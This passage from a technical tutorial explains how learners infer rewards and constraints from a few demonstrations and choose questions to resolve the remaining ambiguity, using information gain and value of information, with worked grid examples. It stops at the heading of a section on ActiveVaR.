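# Asking the demonstrator: active queries that resolve reward and constraint ambiguity left by a few demonstrations

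## What a few demonstrations leave undecided

Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine infers a task from examples a person performs, without a hand-written objective. For example, a driver takes a car through an intersection a few times, or someone clears a table in front of a household robot, and the machine infers the person's goal and the limits they respected. A few examples are rarely enough to determine either one. Active methods therefore add a second stage, in which the machine chooses questions to ask the person and uses the answers to narrow its guesses. The person who shows the task and answers the questions is called the demonstrator (in many experiments, this is a simulated expert), and the machine is called the learner.

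### States, rewards and constraints

Most work in the field describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). In a state s, such as a robot's position on a grid, the learner takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory τ is the resulting sequence of states and actions. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to every step. A trajectory's return R(τ) is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ a little below one so that later rewards count for less. The optimal policy has the highest expected return.

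A constraint is a condition that behaviour must meet, even if meeting it means less reward. Constrained MDPs express this with a cost function and a threshold, and permit a policy only if its expected total cost is at or below the threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard from soft constraints by their thresholds. A constraint is hard if the threshold is the lowest possible cost, normally zero, so that no trajectory may enter a forbidden state. With a higher threshold the constraint is soft, and some trajectories may have high costs as long as the average does not exceed the threshold.

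Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as known and infers the constraints that explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Both often assume that reward or cost depends on a few measured features of behaviour, such as speed or distance to a person.

Either kind of inference needs a model of how goals produce behaviour. People do not always take the best path, so the common choice is a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks better trajectories with exponentially higher probability. For a world without random transitions, with reward r and constraint set C, the formula is

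P(τ | r, C) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z if τ satisfies C, and 0 otherwise.

Z is the sum of exp(β R) over all permitted trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to one. The coefficient β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses paths with higher returns. If two permitted paths have returns of 10 and 9, the demonstrator chooses the better one with probability 0.5 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1, and more than 0.99 at β = 5. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) gives a step-by-step version of the rule for worlds in which actions may not have their intended effect, and it also assigns forbidden actions probability zero.

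Bayes' rule then turns the model around. Given demonstrations D,

P(r, C | D) ∝ P(D | r, C) · P(r, C).

The last factor is the prior, the learner's belief before it saw any demonstrations, and the left-hand side is the posterior. A candidate that forbids something the demonstrator did drops to zero probability. The other candidates gain or lose probability according to how well they predict the demonstrations.

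### Different explanations of the same path

Often several candidates predict the demonstrations equally well, and more of the same data will not separate them. Rewards are the best-studied case. If every action earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward fits any demonstration. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) reviews a less obvious source of ambiguity called potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only a quantity fixed by the starting state, so the ranking of policies does not change.

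If a demonstrator's randomness takes the Boltzmann form, full knowledge of the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this generally fails once safety constraints are present. They also show that for a learned reward to carry over to new dynamics and new constraints, the learner must know the true reward up to an added constant.

An avoided state is ambiguous in another way. If the demonstrator never steps on a particular rug, the rug may be off limits, slow to cross, or nowhere near the route. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the demonstrator makes a detour that is consistent with three different sets of blocked cells. A blocked central row explains the extra steps, while blocked rows at the top and bottom would hardly have changed the path, so the detour is no evidence for or against them.

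McPherson and colleagues simulated 100 noisy demonstrations, far more than most people would care to give. The demonstrator could move in eight directions on a grid, and each move had a 10 per cent chance of slipping in some other direction. An algorithm then added one constraint at a time, always the one that most raised the likelihood of the data. The first few additions raised it drastically, and the fifth was still a true constraint. For the sixth, the algorithm wrongly picked a spot right at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered and missed the real constraints outside it.

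A reward penalty and a hard constraint can also produce the same path. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest route to a goal earns 10 and passes through a state s_c, the second shortest earns 9 and avoids it, and the demonstrator always takes the second. The learner can conclude that s_c is forbidden, or that entering it carries a penalty slightly more than 1, say 1.5. Both explain the detour, since 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 is less than 9. If the reward for the longer route then drops to 8, a learner that inferred the penalty will go through s_c for 8.5, while one that inferred the constraint will still avoid it.

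Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this coincidence holds under mild conditions: some policy must satisfy the constraints, and the demonstrator's objective must include a strictly convex term such as an entropy bonus. The best constrained policy is then also the best unconstrained policy for the reward minus a suitably weighted cost. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour in one environment alone whether the demonstrator is obeying a constraint or avoiding a penalty. The weight is right only for that environment, however, and the penalised reward may not work if the dynamics or the constraints change.

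Soft constraints are even harder to explain as penalties in the reward. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, construct a case with one state and two actions, where the constraints allow each action at most half the time. The only permitted policy is to choose each action with equal probability. A reward that makes this policy optimal has to value both actions equally, so always taking the first action is also optimal under that reward, even though it breaks the constraint. Lindner, Chen and colleagues also show that one penalty, shared across two tasks with different rewards, may be unable to account for the demonstrator's behaviour in both. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, avoid this second problem by rescaling the learned constraint for each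 task.

### Why constraints are the harder case

Each choice a demonstrator makes gives some evidence about the reward, because it favours one option over another. Evidence about constraints is scarcer, because demonstrations normally show only permitted behaviour. A driving demonstration, for example, would not include hitting a pedestrian to show that it is wrong. The learner therefore has to classify behaviour as permitted or forbidden when all its examples are of permitted behaviour.

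*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) offers a substitute for the missing examples of violations. If the demonstrator took the best permitted path under the task's objective, then any path that scores better and obeys the known rules must break an unknown one. The method samples such paths and looks for a map of forbidden cells that includes at least one cell from each sampled path and none from the demonstrations.

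A 5 × 5 grid has 2^25 (about 33.5 million) possible sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations alone narrow these to 256, and considering the higher-reward paths the demonstrator didn't take narrows them to 3. The method can never narrow them further, because the remaining sets differ over two cells and no task on that grid has a higher-reward path that runs through only one of the two.

A path with a lower objective value than the demonstration must contain something forbidden, but its existence doesn't show where. Chou and colleagues also derive limits on how much of a forbidden region can be identified this way. If the system moves at most a distance Δx per step, only the outermost shell of thickness Δx can be proven forbidden. Under a shortest-distance objective, a straight stretch of path proves nothing, since no shorter path exists. The demonstrator also has to be good at the task.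 If a demonstration's objective value may exceed the optimum by up to a fraction δ, only paths with values below the demonstration's value divided by 1 + δ count as proof, and for a sloppy demonstrator few such paths exist.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, drop the assumption that the dynamics are known in advance. They fit a local model of the dynamics to the demonstrations, use it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward, and train a neural network to treat these as violations. In simulated control tasks, they report more accurate constraints and safer behaviour than earlier offline methods, which relied on recorded data that could include real violations. The synthetic violations still depend on the assumption that the demonstrator would have taken the better path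 if that path had been allowed. The main method also assumes that the reward is known, and a learner with the wrong reward would generate false violations.

### Forbidding too much, forbidding too little

With no real violations to learn from, a learner can go to either of two extremes. One is to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. Each added prohibition that leaves the demonstrations untouched removes terms from Z and raises the likelihood of the demonstrated path, so a learner that only maximises likelihood will keep adding them. Kim and colleagues describe the same degenerate solution in a setting where the learner's policy puts some probability on every reachable state. The constraint is selected to distinguish the learner from the demonstrator, and the one that does this best forbids every state the demonstrator did not visit. This constraint fits the data perfectly but is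 nearly useless for the next task. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) gives a similar warning about methods that treat an action as safe only if it falls within the distribution of the demonstrations.

Researchers have two standard remedies. One penalizes each prohibition, so that the learner prefers the smallest set of forbidden state-action pairs that still explains the detours. Kim and colleagues develop the other, which pools demonstrations of several tasks. A robot should not break plates whether it is serving food or washing up, and demonstrations of both tasks cover more of the kitchen, leaving less unvisited space for the learner to forbid by mistake. Even then, their condition for identifying a constraint exactly requires as many distinct optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, each reaching the constraint's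 limit. A 10 × 10 grid with four moves would require 400 such policies.

The opposite extreme is to forbid only the cells that the data prove must be forbidden. Chou and colleagues find these by assuming each cell is safe in turn and checking whether any map is still consistent with the data. If none is, the cell must be forbidden. Under their assumptions, the resulting set never includes a safe cell, but in their experiments it tended to miss much of the true forbidden region, so a robot that treated every other cell as safe would be in danger.

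### A safe set without questions: CoCoRL

Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), the method of Lindner and colleagues, is the most careful version of staying close to the demonstrations. It assumes that all the demonstrations are safe and share the same constraints, but it does not require knowledge of any demonstrator's reward.

CoCoRL summarises each demonstrated policy by its feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these totals. Suppose one driver scores 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for closeness to other cars, and a second driver scores 0.4 and 0.6. A policy halfway between them scores 0.6 and 0.4. Its cost is the average of the two drivers' costs whatever the hidden weights are, so if both of their costs are below the threshold, so is its cost. The same holds for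 every mixture of any number of demonstrations, so the set of all mixtures, their convex hull, is safe. The learner can optimise a new reward inside it with standard constrained reinforcement learning.

No set larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. Lindner and colleagues show that for any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints fits all the demonstrations but forbids that policy.

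In grid experiments with 10 × 10 cells and 100 random seeds, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, while none of the IRL-based alternatives learned to be safe. Driving experiments at a simulated four-way intersection, with synthetic demonstrations, gave similar results. IRL mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances wherever these conflicted with the reward. Because CoCoRL is cautious, it needed about 200 driving demonstrations before its policies achieved high returns. When the safe set was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, and the program fell back on a default controller that stands still before the intersection and gets no reward.

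Lindner and colleagues prove that regret goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate, whether the demonstrators are perfect or Boltzmann-rational. Regret here is the value lost by following the learner's policy instead of the best permitted one. The bound for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators is very loose. With β = 1, two features, γ = 0.9 and a safe region with four corners, it requires around two billion demonstrations to guarantee zero regret with 95 per cent probability.

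Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of old behaviour cannot meaningfully generalise and may do very badly on a new task. The driving results partly answer this objection, because CoCoRL learned only from left and right turns and then drove straight across the intersection safely and with good returns. But the objection still holds for any task whose best policy lies outside the hull, because the learner cannot choose that policy even if it is safe.

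If the demonstrations are exactly optimal, some policies outside the hull are provably unsafe. Each of these policies lies beyond one of the demonstrations, in the direction away from all the others. It would have earned more than that demonstration under any reward that made the demonstration the best choice, so a constraint must have ruled it out. The proof excludes degenerate cases, such as a demonstrator with no preferences. Whether the other policies outside the hull are safe is undecided, and Lindner and colleagues suggest starting with this undecided region in an active version of CoCoRL.

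### Two cells, X and Y

A small example shows what a question can do, and later sections reuse it. A robot watches a demonstrator walk from a start to a goal. The direct route crosses cell X and then cell Y. The demonstrator, who is assumed to take the shortest permitted path, takes the only detour, which avoids both cells. Before the demonstration, the robot assigned each cell a probability of 1/2 of being forbidden, independently of the other.

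| Which cells are forbidden | Prior | Probability of the detour | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| X only | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Y only | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |

The detour rules out the possibility that neither cell is forbidden, and the other three possibilities are equally likely. Each cell is now forbidden with probability 2/3, but the two are no longer independent, because if X is allowed, Y must be forbidden. Watching the same walk again would not resolve this ambiguity, which is the same one Chou and colleagues were left with on their grid after four demonstrations.

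Both extreme readings go wrong here. If the robot avoids every cell not demonstrated, it rules out both X and Y, although only one of them is forbidden in two of the three possible cases. If it avoids only the cells that the demonstration proves are forbidden, it rules out neither, because either one on its own could be allowed. It would then take the direct route, which the demonstration proved to be forbidden.

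The table gives "Neither" a probability of zero because it assumes a perfect demonstrator. If the direct route has a return of 10, the detour has a return of 9, and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, "Neither" keeps a posterior probability of about 8 per cent, because a demonstrator with no reason to take the detour would still take it 27 per cent of the time. At β = 5, the posterior probability falls to about 0.2 per cent.

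### The query loop

Adding more demonstrations of the same kind resolves this ambiguity slowly. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) points out that inferring constraints from whatever demonstrations are available can take a great many of them, which is a reason to choose the next one deliberately. A query is any request by the learner for extra information from the demonstrator. The learner may ask about a single state or side effect, ask for a choice between two behaviours, or request a new demonstration from a chosen starting point. The procedure has four steps.

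1. **Infer.** The learner computes its posterior over rewards, constraints or both from the data so far. For the robot this is 1/3 each for "X only", "Y only" and "both".
2. **Score candidate queries.** An acquisition function gives each possible query a number for how useful its answer would be. A common choice is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that an answer would bring; another is the regret an answer would prevent.
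3. **Ask.** The learner puts the highest-scoring query to the demonstrator. Some methods also point out which feature the existing data leave underspecified, so that the demonstrator knows what to clarify.
4. **Update.** Bayes' rule absorbs the answer and the loop starts again, unless a stopping rule finds that further answers are not worth their cost. If the robot asks about X and hears that it is allowed, only "Y only" survives and the matter is closed. If it hears that X is forbidden, "X only" and "both" remain at 1/2 each, and Y is as uncertain as it was before the demonstration.

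## Scoring a question by how much the answer would teach

After watching the detour, the robot in the example gives "X only", "Y only" and "both" a probability of 1/3 each. To choose between questions, it needs a number for how uncertain it is now and another for how uncertain an answer would leave it. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each hypothesis and the sum runs over all of them. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Entropy is zero when a single hypothesis has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. The robot's three equal hypotheses have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

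The expected information gain of a query is the current entropy of the learner's beliefs minus the average entropy after the answer. To compute this average, the learner weights each possible answer by the probability it currently assigns to that answer.

If the robot asks whether X is forbidden, the answer is no with probability 1/3, which leaves one hypothesis and zero entropy. The answer is yes with probability 2/3, which leaves two equally likely hypotheses and one bit of entropy. The average remaining entropy is 0.667 bits, so the question reduces entropy by an average of 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits. By symmetry, asking about Y gives the same reduction.

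The robot could also ask for a new demonstration. Suppose that from another start, a 4-step route to the goal crosses X, a 5-step route crosses Y, and an 8-step route avoids both. A demonstrator who takes the shortest permitted path would take a different path under each hypothesis, so one demonstration would show which hypothesis is correct.

| | Is X forbidden? | Is Y forbidden? | Walk from the old start | Walk from the new start |
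|---|---|---|---|---|
| X only | yes | no | detour | 5 steps, through Y |
| Y only | no | yes | detour | 4 steps, through X |
| Both | yes | yes | detour | 8 steps, round both |
| Expected gain (bits) | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 | 1.585 |

The robot could reach the same certainty by asking yes-or-no questions about cells. It would always need one question and would need a second with probability 2/3, so it would ask 1.67 questions on average. The total expected gain is the same, 0.918 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.585 bits. But information gain ignores effort, and a yes or no may be much easier to give than an eight-step walk. Choosing the highest-scoring query each time also ignores what later questions could add. Most methods accept this limitation because planning a whole sequence of questions takes far more computation.

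### Randomness that an answer cannot remove

The same gain can be calculated from the answers instead of the hypotheses:

EIG = H(answer) − average of H(answer | hypothesis).

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the learner now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew the truth. For a reliable yes-or-no answer the second term is zero, so the value of the question about X is the entropy of an answer with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, which is 0.918 bits.

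From the same new start, with a reward of −1 per step and β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses its route partly at random. If only X is forbidden, it takes the 5-step route with probability 0.953 and the 8-step route otherwise. If only Y is forbidden, it takes the 4-step route with probability 0.982 and the 8-step route otherwise. With the three hypotheses still at 1/3 each, the entropy of the observed path is 1.583 bits, almost as high as before. But 0.135 bits come from the demonstrator's own randomness, which leaves an information gain of 1.448 bits. If the robot sees the 8-step route, it can now be only 94 per cent sure that both cells are forbidden.

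Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if an answer can remove it and aleatoric if an answer cannot. The aleatoric part is small in this example, but elsewhere it can be nearly all of the total. A score that counts both parts may then lead the learner to ask the wrong question.

### Policy entropy

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced active queries to IRL in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner picks a state, and the demonstrator gives the action to take there. The learner cannot read which state to pick directly from the posterior, because the posterior is a distribution over whole reward functions. Uncertainty about the reward also does not always mean uncertainty about what to do. For example, in a state with only one available action, every reward function leads to the same choice.

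Lopes and colleagues therefore measured uncertainty about the policy, one state at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so each candidate reward function implies a definite probability for each action. The learner draws many reward functions from its posterior and works out these probabilities for each. It then divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins and records the fraction μ(k) of the sampled reward functions that put the probability of action a in bin k. The score of a state is the entropy of these fractions, averaged over the available actions A:

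score(s) = −(1/|A|) Σ_a Σ_k μ_sa(k) log μ_sa(k).

If an action's probability falls in the same bin under every sampled reward function, that action adds nothing to the score. The learner asks about the state with the highest score.

In the simplest test, 21 states lay on a line from −1 to 1, and the reward was a quadratic with its peak at 0.15. The initial demonstration covered only the three states at each end, which showed that the peak was somewhere between them. The learner then asked about the states at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and its policy converged to the optimal policy. This sequence of questions roughly follows the bisection method, in which each question cuts the remaining interval in two.

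On larger problems, the benefit depended on what the learner knew in advance. In a 15 × 15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, active queries needed about a third as many samples as random ones to reach the same policy error. In a 10 × 10 grid where every cell had its own unknown reward, active queries showed no apparent advantage over 50 trials. When rewards are independent, an action in one cell reveals little about the right action in another, so the learner has to sample most cells in whatever order. Active queries help when an answer about one state also narrows the possibilities for others, as it does when the same few parameters set the reward everywhere.

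Sampling the posterior was also computationally demanding. A 100-state grid took around 12,000 reward functions, and the learner had to solve a planning problem for each. Lopes and colleagues reduced the number of reward functions to 70 by first finding the most likely one and then sampling only near it. This may misrepresent the posterior if two very different reward functions both explain the data well.

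### Generalized binary search

Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the number of questions needed by GBS-IRL, a method related to policy entropy, which was introduced without such a bound. They treat each candidate reward function as a table of the best action in every state. Candidates with identical tables count as one, so the method searches for the right policy without determining the exact reward values.

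In an ordinary binary search, the best question splits the remaining candidates in half. GBS-IRL extends this to more than two actions. Let h(s, a) be +1 if candidate h makes a the best action in state s, and −1 if it does not. The learner computes

W(s) = max_a Σ_h p(h) h(s, a)

and normally asks about the state with the lowest W. If each candidate has exactly one best action per state, W equals 2m − 1, where m is the total probability of the candidates that favour the leading action. W is 1 if all candidates agree and 0 if the leading action has half the probability behind it. In the X and Y example, the old start has W = 1. At the new start, if the three routes part at the first step, each first step has probability 1/3 and W is −1/3.

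When no state has a low W, the learner looks for two neighbouring groups of states that have different leading actions, where only one candidate changes its recommendation between the groups. That candidate is worth testing because it must carry enough weight to change the leading action. The learner chooses which of the two groups to ask about with equal probability.

Because demonstrators make mistakes, an answer that contradicts a candidate lowers its probability without eliminating it. The learner assumes an error rate for this update and must set it higher than the true one. Under the method's assumptions, the most probable candidate is the correct one with probability above 1 − δ once the number of queries t satisfies

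t ≥ (1/λ) log(|H| / δ),

where |H| is the number of candidates and the logarithm is natural. The rate λ depends on how reliable the answers are and how evenly the available questions can split the candidates, and it is never more than 1/4. At a rate close to 1/4, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05 require 40 queries, and a million candidates require only 68. Perfect halving with reliable answers would identify one candidate among 1,000 in 10 questions, so the guarantee is loose even in the best case. Noise makes it looser. With two actions, a demonstrator who is right 90 per cent of the time and a learner that assumes 85 per cent, λ falls to 0.069 or less, and the bound for 1,000 candidates rises to at least 145 queries.

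The bound also relies on two assumptions about the candidates. One is that a chain of neighbours connects any two groups of states, with only one candidate changing its recommendation at each link. Melo and Lopes point out that this assumption fails if the reward functions are flexible enough to produce every possible policy. The learner then has to sample every state sufficiently, and active selection can save very little. This agrees with the result on the 10 × 10 grid.

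The other assumption is that every state has a single best action. Grid worlds often violate it, since going up and then right may be as good as going right and then up, and Melo and Lopes' own test problems had such ties. A more cautious update can handle ties, but λ may then fall to zero, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Melo and Lopes recover some guarantees by requiring the learner to find at least one optimal action per state instead of all of them.

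### Scoring whole demonstrations

For some tasks, single actions are an awkward thing to ask for. A driver can more easily drive for a while in a simulator than label hundreds of unrelated snapshots. Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023) proposed a score for queries of this kind in *Trajectory-Based Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Demonstration*. The learner chooses only the starting state, and the demonstrator continues from there. As Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method, the learner averages the demonstrator's action probabilities over its posterior and takes the entropy of the result in each state. The score of a start is the expected sum of these entropies along the demonstration:

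score(s₀) = E_τ [ Σ_t H(a | s_t) ].

This action entropy differs from the policy entropy of Lopes and colleagues, which measures how much the action probabilities vary across the candidate reward functions. Action entropy measures how unpredictable the next action is, for whatever reason, so it corresponds to the first term of the information gain formula without the term that is subtracted from it. The sum also counts the same uncertainty more than once. If one unknown fact determines the right action in five states along a route, all five add to the score, even though the first action may already have revealed that fact.

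Reward-EIG, which Bajgar and colleagues propose, is the expected information gain about the reward from a whole demonstration:

Reward-EIG(s₀) = E_r E_τ [ log P(τ | r, s₀) − log P(τ | s₀, D) ].

Here r is a reward function drawn from the posterior, and τ is a demonstration that a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with that reward would give from s₀. The bracket compares how well the learner could predict τ if it knew r with how well it can predict τ now. In the X and Y example with a perfect demonstrator, each path from the new start has probability 1 under its own hypothesis and 1/3 under the posterior. The log probabilities therefore differ by log₂ 3, the same 1.585 bits as before.

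An exact calculation is rarely possible, because there are too many reward functions and demonstrations to list. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a Monte Carlo estimate for each candidate start:

1. Draw a set of reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, work out the Boltzmann-rational policy and simulate several demonstrations from the start.
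3. Multiply the action probabilities along each simulated demonstration to get its probability under the reward function that produced it. Do the same for every other sampled reward function and average the results to get its probability under the posterior. The chances of the world's own random transitions cancel out, so the learner can leave them out of both.
4. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, and average over all the simulated demonstrations.

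The learner therefore never has to recompute its posterior for each imagined answer. But because the second probability includes the reward function that produced the demonstration, the ratio can't exceed the number of sampled reward functions. With 100 samples, the estimate can't exceed 6.6 bits, however informative the query is.

Bajgar and colleagues add simulated demonstrations from starts where the estimated gain is high or still uncertain, which avoids wasting effort on starts that are clearly poor. An equal split across all starts needed about twice as many simulations to match the result. In their later experiments, sampling the posterior took between 5 seconds and about 5 minutes per query on a single processor thread, and scoring added negligible time.

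### The jail

Bajgar and colleagues designed a small grid to expose the weakness of action entropy. It has a goal worth 100, ordinary cells worth −1, and three kinds of obstacle (mud, water and lava) with unknown rewards between −100 and 0. A "jail" cell in one corner has a negative reward, and the learner cannot leave it. The learner has to find out the obstacles' rewards and may ask for a demonstration from any cell.

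The demonstrator has five actions, four moves and staying put. In the jail they all have the same effect, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each with probability 1/5. The entropy of that choice is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions. A demonstration that starts in the jail stays there, so every step contributes the maximum to the score, and no other start can score higher.

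The demonstration from the jail teaches the learner nothing, because the demonstrator's choices there have the same probabilities whatever mud, water and lava are worth. Both terms of the information-gain formula are 2.32 bits per action, so their difference is zero. The posterior and the scores therefore do not change, and the learner keeps asking for demonstrations from the jail for as long as the experiment runs.

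The learner found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs with Reward-EIG. It did the same with PAC-EIG, a related score that measures information about regret.

The same problem arises wherever actions tie, not only in a jail. Suppose the learner knows that three actions in one state are equally good and all others are very bad. The action entropy there is about log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. In a second state, one of two actions is best and the learner does not know which, so the entropy is at most about one bit. Action entropy is higher in the first state, even though the learner has nothing to find out there. If a learner that chooses questions by action entropy can ask for single actions in terminal states, where actions have no effect, it will always ask there.

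Milder versions of the problem appeared in grids without a jail. On an 8 × 8 grid with random rewards, action entropy stopped giving significant improvements after about 50 queries, because the learner kept returning to states with several similarly good actions. On the same grid, the information-gain scores reached lower uncertainty about the reward and lower regret than all the earlier scores except ActiveVaR, a regret-based method that roughly matched them. On a 7 × 7 grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that action entropy beat random queries at first and then levelled off. Action entropy is a fair guide to choosing queries early on, when much of the unpredictability in the demonstrator's actions comes from the learner's ignorance, but as the learner improves, the demonstrator's randomness accounts for more of what remains.

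Subtracting this randomness requires knowing how large it is. Bajgar and colleagues assume that the learner knows β, and their demonstrators were simulations that followed the Boltzmann formula exactly. A learner that sets β too high for a real person would treat some of that person's mistakes as evidence about the reward.

### Asking where the best action is already known

Policy entropy does not favor querying the jail, because all candidate reward functions give the same action probabilities there. It has a different weakness, which Bajgar and colleagues illustrate with two states, each with two actions, and β = 2. The actions differ only in their immediate rewards.

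In state s₁, the first action is worth 5 or 7 with equal probability, and the second is worth 1. The policy chooses the first action with probability 0.9997 if its reward is 5 and 0.999994 if its reward is 7. These are two different policies, each with probability 1/2, so the entropy over policies is exactly 1.0 bit even though the first action is certainly better.

In state s₀, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. They are equal if both are worth 3 (0.81) or both are worth 2 (0.01), and the demonstrator then chooses each half the time. The first action is better with probability 0.09, and so is the second. This makes three possible policies, with probabilities 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, and an entropy of

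0.82 × 0.286 + 2 × 0.09 × 3.474 = 0.860 bits.

Policy entropy is higher in s₁, so the learner asks there, although the answer cannot change what it should do. The learner still has a 9 per cent chance of picking the worse action in s₀.

This calculation counts any two different probabilities as different policies, however close they are. The original method sorts probabilities into bins. With K = 10, the value Bajgar and colleagues used in their experiments, 0.9997 and 0.999994 fall in the same bin, so s₁ scores zero. The score of s₀ stays at 0.860, and the learner asks the right question. The example is therefore a fair objection to exact policy entropy, but at β = 2 it does not affect the binned version.

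With a less reliable demonstrator (β = 0.25), s₁ scores higher than s₀. Under the two possible rewards in s₁, the demonstrator takes the better action with probability 0.73 or 0.82. These fall into different bins, so s₁ scores 1.0 again. The possible probabilities in s₀ are now 0.44, 0.50 and 0.56, which fall into only two bins, so its score drops to 0.44.

Reward-EIG behaves much the same way in this example. At β = 2, one answer yields an expected 0.085 bits in s₀ and about 0.0001 in s₁, since the demonstrator will almost certainly choose the first action in s₁ whatever it is worth. At β = 0.25, the order reverses, with 0.002 bits for s₀ and 0.008 for s₁, because the noisier demonstrator errs often enough in s₁ that the error frequency gives some information about whether the reward is 5 or 7. This information is useful to a researcher who wants to know the reward itself, for example to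 understand what motivates a mouse in a maze. A robot that only has to choose an action would gain nothing from it, because the first action is better either way.

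## Scoring a question by the regret it would prevent, and deciding when to stop

The robot in the running example now gets a new task. The route through X takes 4 steps, the route around it takes 8, and neither enters Y. Each step adds a penalty of 1, and entering a forbidden cell adds 100. Since X is forbidden with probability 2/3, the route through it has an expected penalty of 4 + 2/3 × 100 = 70.67. Without further information, the robot takes the route around X, for a penalty of 8.

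Suppose the robot may put one question to a reliable demonstrator before it sets off.

| Question | Answer | Probability | Chance that X is forbidden | Best route | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is X forbidden? | no | 1/3 | 0 | through X | 4 |
| Is X forbidden? | yes | 2/3 | 1 | round | 8 |
| Is Y forbidden? | no | 1/3 | 1 | round | 8 |
| Is Y forbidden? | yes | 2/3 | 1/2 | round | 8 |

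Asking about X lowers the expected cost from 8 to 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 8 = 6.67, so the question is worth 1.33. Asking about Y is worth nothing, because the robot goes around whatever the answer is. Both questions yield 0.918 bits, so ranking them by information gain would produce a tie.

### What an answer is worth

The figures 1.33 and 0 are values of information, a concept that Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, trace to work on decision analysis by Howard and by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s. For a query q,

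VoI(q) = E_answer[ max_π V(π | D, answer) ] − max_π V(π | D),

where V(π | D) is the expected return of policy π under the posterior. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) uses the same idea to score a choice between two actions, by how much the answer should raise the value of the current state. The best return that any policy could achieve does not depend on what the learner asks, so VoI is also the expected drop in regret. In the example, going round has a regret of 4 if X is allowed, which is 1.33 on average, and the answer about X removes all of it.

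The value of a question depends on the size of the penalty as well as on the probabilities. With a penalty of 7 instead of 100, the robot would still go round at first, because the route through X would have an expected cost of 8.67. But if it then learned that Y is forbidden, the chance that X is forbidden would fall to 1/2, the expected cost of the route through X would fall to 7.5, and the robot would switch to that route. The question about Y would now be worth 0.33.

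A related case is a state that every route must cross. Its reward changes the total return but not the choice of route, so *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies agents that are penalized for each reward they ask to see, concludes that an agent should never query it. The method estimates the value of a query by comparing an agent that knows the reward with one that does not. It also accounts for the query penalty and the number of episodes left. The number of episodes matters in the running example too, where the answer about X saves 1.33 on one trip and 133 on a hundred identical trips.

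Exact calculation is easy with three hypotheses and two routes. Bajgar and colleagues point out that in a full IRL problem, the learner would have to consider, for every candidate query, every possible reward and every demonstration that might follow from that reward. For each combination, it would have to recompute the posterior, find the new best policy and evaluate that policy's regret.

Practical methods therefore use substitutes. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) maintains a probability distribution over each policy's return and chooses queries that help find a good policy, leaving irrelevant parts of the reward unknown. ActiveVaR scores a state by how much the learner's current policy might lose from there. PAC-EIG scores a state by how much a demonstration would reveal about the policy's mistakes.

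### ActiveVaR

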